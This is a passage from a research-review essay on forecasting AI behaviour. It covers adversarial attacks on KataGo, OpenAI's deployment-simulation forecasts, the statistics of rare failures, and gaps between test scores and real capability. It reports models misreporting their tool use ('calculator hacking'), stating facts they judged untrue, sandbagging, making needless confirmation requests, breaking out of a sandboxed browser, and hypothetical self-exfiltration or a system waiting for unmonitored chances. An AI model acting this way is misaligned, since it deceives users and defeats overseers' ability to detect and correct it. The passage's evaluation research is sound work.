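The principle doesn't apply where people already know the best play. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no opponent, however intelligent, can then beat them. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if play is confined to the board. A superintelligent player with some way of reaching the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that before relying on a task's simplicity, a developer has to establish that the system can affect nothing outside the task.

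Unpredictable behaviour doesn't prove strength. Yudkowsky notes that a system less capable than a person might still surprise that person by searching among options that people find hard to think about. A developer who sees a model do something strange can't tell from that alone whether the model is very good or very bad at the task.

Unknown aims are a more serious limit. Yampolskiy accepts that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in vague terms, such as making the world better. Defenders of the view answer that people can still infer something from a system's strength when they don't know its aim. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that it carried electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, many different aims would lead a capable system to gather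 resources and protect its ability to act, an idea called instrumental convergence. This allows a rough forecast, but a far less confident one than the passenger in the car can make, because people still can't predict which resources the system will try to get, when it will try, or whether it will try at all in the task at hand.

### When the weaker player wins

Even when a system's aim is known, its strength may be a poor guide to the result. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A Go program's aim is clear, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

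In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an opponent, which they called an adversary, by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of those games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to estimate KataGo's replies.

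Their first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary. This one learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured whole. KataGo didn't notice the danger until it was too late. The new adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best humans, and it still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

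The adversary is terrible at Go and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. A single rating scale, like the one in the chess example, would put KataGo at the top, the amateurs below it and the adversary at the bottom. It would predict a near-certain win for KataGo against the adversary, but the adversary almost always wins. A single number therefore can't capture strength in Go, even at a level where, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, rankings should have become more consistent.

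The experiment also shows in practice why Yampolskiy's proof fails. A much weaker player predicted KataGo's replies well enough to set a trap because it could consult a copy of KataGo's network, even though the network alone doesn't play exactly as KataGo does when it looks ahead. Human experts later learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it. They could predict one mistake, even though they couldn't predict or match the rest of the programs' play.

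It might seem that a weakness this simple would be easy to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had started to include positions with the ring trick in its training. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary beat a version from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different trick altogether, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 at a lower setting.
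- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. A fresh adversary still beat the final version 81% of the time at a moderate setting, after less than 5% as much computing as had gone into the defended program.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. The ring trick worked on the new program too.

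Deeper search made some attacks on KataGo less effective, and each round of training protected it against the attacks it had already faced. But KataGo didn't learn the general lesson about rings that a human beginner picks up from a short explanation.

This substantially qualifies the view that strength makes results foreseeable. KataGo's record supports a confident forecast against opponents who try to win by playing good Go, but not against one trained specifically to exploit it. The same may be true of other AI systems, whose strength is measured under some range of conditions and may not extend to conditions designed to make them fail. A weaker defender can sometimes win, which might encourage people who hope to contain a very strong system. However, the adversaries needed a huge number of practice games against an opponent that never changed, and people defending against a system acting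 in the world might not get a second attempt.

### Do failures become more erratic as models improve?

The Go results concern deliberate attacks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how AI models fail when nobody is attacking them. They wanted to know whether a model that goes wrong does so consistently, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. They ran models on the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

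error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The researchers call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but more erratic.

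The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. They found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where they trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they improved faster at heading for the right point than at following a steady path to it.

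These results are easy to overinterpret because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when variance falls. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, so variance makes up 40% of its error. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, which raises the share to 67%. But the larger model's answers vary only half as much from run to run, so they might well be easier to predict.

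Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model varies across runs, so their experiment also doesn't test Vinge's Principle, which concerns what a less capable observer can foresee. A chess engine that always plays the same move in the same position has no variance, but a beginner still can't predict its moves.

The results do bear on the claim that a strong system will reliably reach its goal. The passenger expects to arrive because the driver corrects every wrong turn. If a model's errors build up over a long task, knowing its aim and average strength won't help much in predicting where a particular run will end. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. But a system acting in the world often can't take back an action and try again. They therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial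 accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That forecast goes further than the data. The models were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and most of the tasks had a known right answer, which the researchers needed to measure bias. They also say that their tasks probably didn't reward the models for the wrong thing. Where training does, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because other errors would shrink while it remained. A strong model would then reliably steer towards a result other than the one its developers wanted.

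To test directly whether stronger models are harder to predict, researchers would need forecasters to guess what models of different strengths will do on the same tasks. The researchers would then compare how often the forecasters were right about each model's actions and about its results.

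## The view that behaviour can be forecast by watching it

A club player who can't work out a grandmaster's next move can still estimate how likely a move is by counting how often the grandmaster has played it in the same position, which takes no skill at chess. If the grandmaster answered the king's pawn opening with the Sicilian Defence in 600 of 1,000 past games, the chance of another Sicilian is about 60%. Some researchers think people can forecast an AI system's actions in the same way, by running the system many times in realistic conditions and counting how often it does each thing.

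This method suits AI systems better than grandmasters because a developer can run a model hundreds of thousands of times before releasing it, and can repeat the same situation as often as they like. The accuracy of the count depends on the number of runs and how closely they resemble real use, not on how capable the system is. A forecaster can therefore be far less capable than the system and still get the rates right.

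### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. Keep each one up to some message from the user, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
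3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

Most safety tests use prompts written or chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. A model that fails 10% of those might fail one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million. The failure rate on a random sample of real messages is an estimate of the failure rate in use. Real messages also give the model few clues that it is being tested.

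The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5 and three of its successors. It left out business customers, software that calls the model directly and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden content such as harassment to misleading the user about what the model had done.

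For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the team registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By that time people were already using the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, though not strictly made in advance. Some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies, came out like this:

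| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Facts it had marked as untrue in its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, including some the team made retrospectively for earlier models. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Errors in the tail could be roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while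 behaving as though it had searched for something.

A forecast also has to be more accurate than ones that take less work to make. Williams and colleagues compared theirs with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave and that OpenAI already used in launch decisions. When the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Challenging Prompts was correct in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

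The other baseline, which was harder to beat, was a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. OpenAI emphasises the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were also 11 of these, and the simulation was more accurate on eight. This comparison is biased towards the simulation because it selects cases where a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong, and nobody knew before release which cases those would be. The simulation was more accurate on only three of the other nine kinds. It did give warning of some large changes, such as the tripling of false claims about tools, but overall, assuming no change would have been about as accurate as relying on the simulation for every kind.

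The team looked for the source of the errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates the graders found in real use, but this one often didn't. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can foresee how people will use a new model.

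The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the team ran it on a simulated release of that model. OpenAI could have known about the problem before release. But this is only one fault, and a fairly common one, and the team ran the audit after it was discovered.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is easy when the model only has to write a reply, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each of which depends on the state of files and servers at that moment. Giving an unreleased model access to the real servers would risk the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

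Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. They worked from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated session side by side. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

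When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on sessions that GPT-5.4 had produced, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the new model may depart from the recorded sessions and run commands they don't cover.

### Can outsiders do it?

Only OpenAI has access to its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether others could use the method with public data. They repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access.

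The WildChat simulation worked better than one might expect from data that old. With about 100,000 conversations per model, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time. It also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no model in the original conversations had done this.

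Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts based on WildChat conversations had errors about 37 times larger for faults that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks than for other faults. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample contain no more than two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the average forecast only slightly worse, but it roughly tripled the errors in forecasts of concealed uncertainty.

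Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had rated 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. Everyday faults may be a good guide to dangerous ones. On what Sheahan and Carroll call the more cautious reading, Petri's overall scores also depend mainly on common faults, so neither ranking is good evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. They don't know which explanation is right.

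### What a clean record proves

Sometimes the count is zero. Suppose a system has a chance p of doing something on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a treatment may have complications that no patient has suffered yet.

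After 100,000 clean runs, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. OpenAI says its own method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is a limit on detection rather than a rate that a clean sample would rule out. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies will contain one case on average, and none about 37% of the time. To rule out the rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need 600,000 clean runs. A service that sends a billion replies a day would still produce 5,000 cases a day at that rate.

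The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. Williams and colleagues allowed for more than this when estimating kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet described. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.0004%. They registered a threshold of about 0.003%, seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit might need ten examples to notice a new kind, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The assumption that samples are independent can also fail, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. A developer learns much less from a thousand near-copies of one question than from a thousand different questions.

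The value of a clean record therefore depends on how common the behaviour would be if the model were unsafe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this for a test of 520 prompts. A clean record on that test raises the odds that a model does harm 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, it raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response can't double the odds that the true rate is half that.

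### Behaviour too rare to count

A forecaster can do better by measuring how close each run came to going wrong. Even when a reply was harmless, the model had some probability of giving a harmful one. Researchers can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or estimate it by asking the same question many times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that these probabilities follow a pattern. The more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst of them will be, and the increase is regular. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful reply to the worst of n questions, then

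−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

for some constants c and k. To see what this means, write Q as a power of ten. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a chance of 10^−6 of drawing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had asked 1,000 questions and received no harmful reply could see trouble coming.

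Jones and colleagues tested this on questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to the ten most dangerous questions in a small set and compared its forecasts with the results from a larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but simple counting would have given only an upper limit.

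They also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used smaller sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer in larger sets. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the harder cases, where no instructions in the smaller set had made the bad answer more likely than the other. A model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two listed options. The larger sets were never more than 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail.

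Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reach rare replies to a single question by a different route. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect replies from that, and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful reply, then each such reply counts as a thousandth of a case. In general, the estimate is the average over all k replies of

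harmful (1 or 0) × P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe version)

With 500 replies, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while plain sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy.

Their results also show that checking one reply per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Innocuous changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

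Both methods need more access to a model than most outsiders have, or a great many samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that came closest to causing the fault, generates variations on those, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a fault that appears after four rounds has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues measured very long and endlessly repetitive replies this way with as few as 200 runs. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, which don't resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the fault would occur in use.

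### Forecasts for new tasks

Counting how often a behaviour occurs in a sample is a good way to forecast it when future use resembles that sample. Forecasting what a system will do on an unfamiliar task requires some account of what drives its behaviour, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to supply with their propensity model.

In their model, each task has a range of propensities that lead to success, and the researchers infer the system's propensity from its successes and failures. Suppose a system has to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system that gets the first question wrong and the second right therefore has a mild preference for red. With about 250 questions per trait, the researchers find the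 propensity θ that makes the whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

The simple product of two curves has a flaw, which is that its peak is lower for narrow bands. A system with exactly the right propensity would then seem likely to fail. The researchers correct this by dividing by the height of the peak:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − lower limit)) × σ(a′(upper limit − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the sides of the hill steeper when the band is narrow. Success is now certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at either limit.

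To check the measurements, the researchers instructed models to show a trait at seven strengths and compared the instructed strengths with the estimated ones. The correlation was above 0.9 for most models and traits. One exception was Nemotron, which hardly responded to instructions to be more or less introverted, with a correlation of 0.12.

They then tried to predict which questions 12 models would get right on six existing tests that were not designed with propensities in mind. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On tests the predictor had not trained on, adding propensities to capabilities raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar tests, it raised the score by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The gain on unfamiliar tests is small, but those are the tests where counting helps least.

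### Acts that need happen only once

All these methods forecast how often a system will do a certain kind of thing, but not exactly what it will do or when. This hardly matters for everyday faults, because a developer who knows the rate can decide whether it is low enough.

Missing a rare behaviour matters more when a single act could do great damage. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for this afterwards. But they accept that this would still fail if the danger came from a new tool or ability that the old conversations gave the model no occasion to use. A more capable model is likely to have such abilities, and people will use it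 for tasks they never gave the old one.

The grader also has to recognise the behaviour. To detect deception, OpenAI's graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to infer what the model intends, and future models may reason less openly. A grader might approve a harmful strategy because it didn't understand the strategy. A system that waited for a rare opportunity would not behave like a series of independent runs, since its clean record would come from conversations in which the opportunity never arose.

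Even an accurate forecast may not be very reassuring. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside computer in one of every 10 million replies, it would make about 100 attempts a day on a service that sends a billion replies daily, and only one would have to succeed for a copy to get out.

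## Do tests reveal a system's full strength?

OpenAI's testers watched Astra break out of a hardened browser, which proved that it could. The inability argument needs proof that a model can't do something, and Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can ever provide it. Even a model that is doing its best, rather than sandbagging, may score well below its real strength because the testers stopped it too early, gave it poor tools or ran out of hard tasks. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's performance on a test and the best performance it could have given.

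Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to estimate how large such gaps are. They surveyed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools, and having it produce several answers and pick one. Because these techniques had been tested on different tasks, they compared the gains by estimating how much more computing the original training would have needed to achieve the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training computing, and some to more than 20 times. Yet further training to add such a technique typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also puts the gains from elicitation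 at between five and 20 times the training computing.

These figures come from published results on particular benchmarks, and a technique that helps with mathematics may do little for virology. But the figures suggest that test results for a model in its plain form can become outdated within months, even if no one trains a new model.

### Capability as a curve

A model also performs better if it can work for longer. Evaluators measure this work in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they usually stop a run after a fixed number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varies that number and plots success against it, calling the result a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the testers stop, the last score is a lower bound on the model's capability, because more tokens would probably have brought more successes.

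On AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only at 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of these tasks as failures.

A small token budget tends to cut off the longer tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The number of tokens rose roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, and it may not hold in other fields. But it would explain why no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated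 attack on a computer network that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

A model's time horizon, a popular summary of its strength, depends on how many tokens it can use per task. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. With the same increase in tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

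The larger budget also made progress look faster, since newer models used extra tokens more effectively. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons appeared to double every five months in tests with the small budget, a trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months. A regulator who relied on the small-budget tests would then expect fewer than three doublings in the next year instead of almost four.

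### When the curve goes flat

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the technical account of much of this work, including a rule for deciding when a curve has flattened. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and scale it up to a tenfold increase:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

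If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, its score grows by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (3/0.301). McFadyen and colleagues count growth below 1 point as flat.

By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. So were all six models tested at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. These curves don't show the upper limit of the models' performance, and cybersecurity is one of the fields where developers most want to know that limit.

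HealthBench, a test of medical advice, gave the opposite result. All six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. Extra tokens also helped little on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. AISI reports gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. But evaluators already allow up to about 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising that to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points. So some published scores are already close to the best the models can achieve when run this way.

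The difference seems to depend on whether a model can check its own work. A model writing an attack can run it, see that it failed and try something else, whereas one giving medical advice gets no such feedback. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Larger budgets improved results on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on the defensive test, and its run cost less than some that scored lower.

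A flat curve is not enough to establish the ceiling that the inability argument needs. On The Last Ones, the curve was flat for both Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, which got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, which was already completing most of the 32 steps. A curve that is flat for one way of using tokens may also rise for another. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total token budget on HealthBench among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%.

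Someone might object that the models had not simply been much better at medicine all along, since somebody still has to pick the good answer out of the ten.

An attacker can tell which of a model's many attempts succeeded, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a patient usually can't tell which of its answers is right. The best of many attempts is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful the model is to an attacker, but it overstates how useful the model is to a patient.

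### One model, two scores

A test's harness, the software that connects the model to the test, can also limit the model's performance. The harness gives the model its task, passes on its actions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, says people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it.

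Those are the best results in each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, the Standard score was 54.8%, so the gap at the same setting is even wider. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning set to "none" (96.7%) than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

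OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the explanation more credible.

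ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since a shared set-up allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's score. Someone who wants to limit the harm a model could do needs the 99.9% score, because users will have the developer's memory features too.

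A lack of tools can hide even more of a system's capability than a lack of memory. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests models' judgements about research by giving them only material from before a cut-off date and checking their answers against what happened later. It reports that on one family of questions, accuracy rose from almost zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools to search that material. A tester who saw only the score without tools would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

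### Running out of hard tasks

Astra's 99.9% score doesn't show the limit of its ability, because a model that barely manages the hardest game gets the same score as one that manages every game easily. To put an upper limit on a model's strength, evaluators need tasks that it fails.

METR's time horizons become harder to estimate as those tasks run out. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and security tasks, times them, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR fits a falling curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, that crossing point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on very little data.

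In January, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 to stay ahead of the models, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next month. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

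With so few failures, the estimates depend more on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less.

In May, a little over three months after enlarging its task suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It gave the model's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

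Even an accurate 50% horizon would not have been an upper limit, because a model will succeed at some longer tasks and fail at some shorter ones. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published new measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks. The full title of the account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is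 doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they warrant some caution.

METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and it easily found failures on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest a present limit, but a less definite one than a failed software task would, because people have to mark the work and might disagree about what is useful.

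### Abilities that appear suddenly

Longer runs and better tools help evaluators measure the model they have, but the next one may still surprise them. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that as language models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

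Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many such cases, which they called emergent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with independent probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Its chance of answering correctly is then p¹⁰.

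| Accuracy per step (p) | Success on the whole task (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

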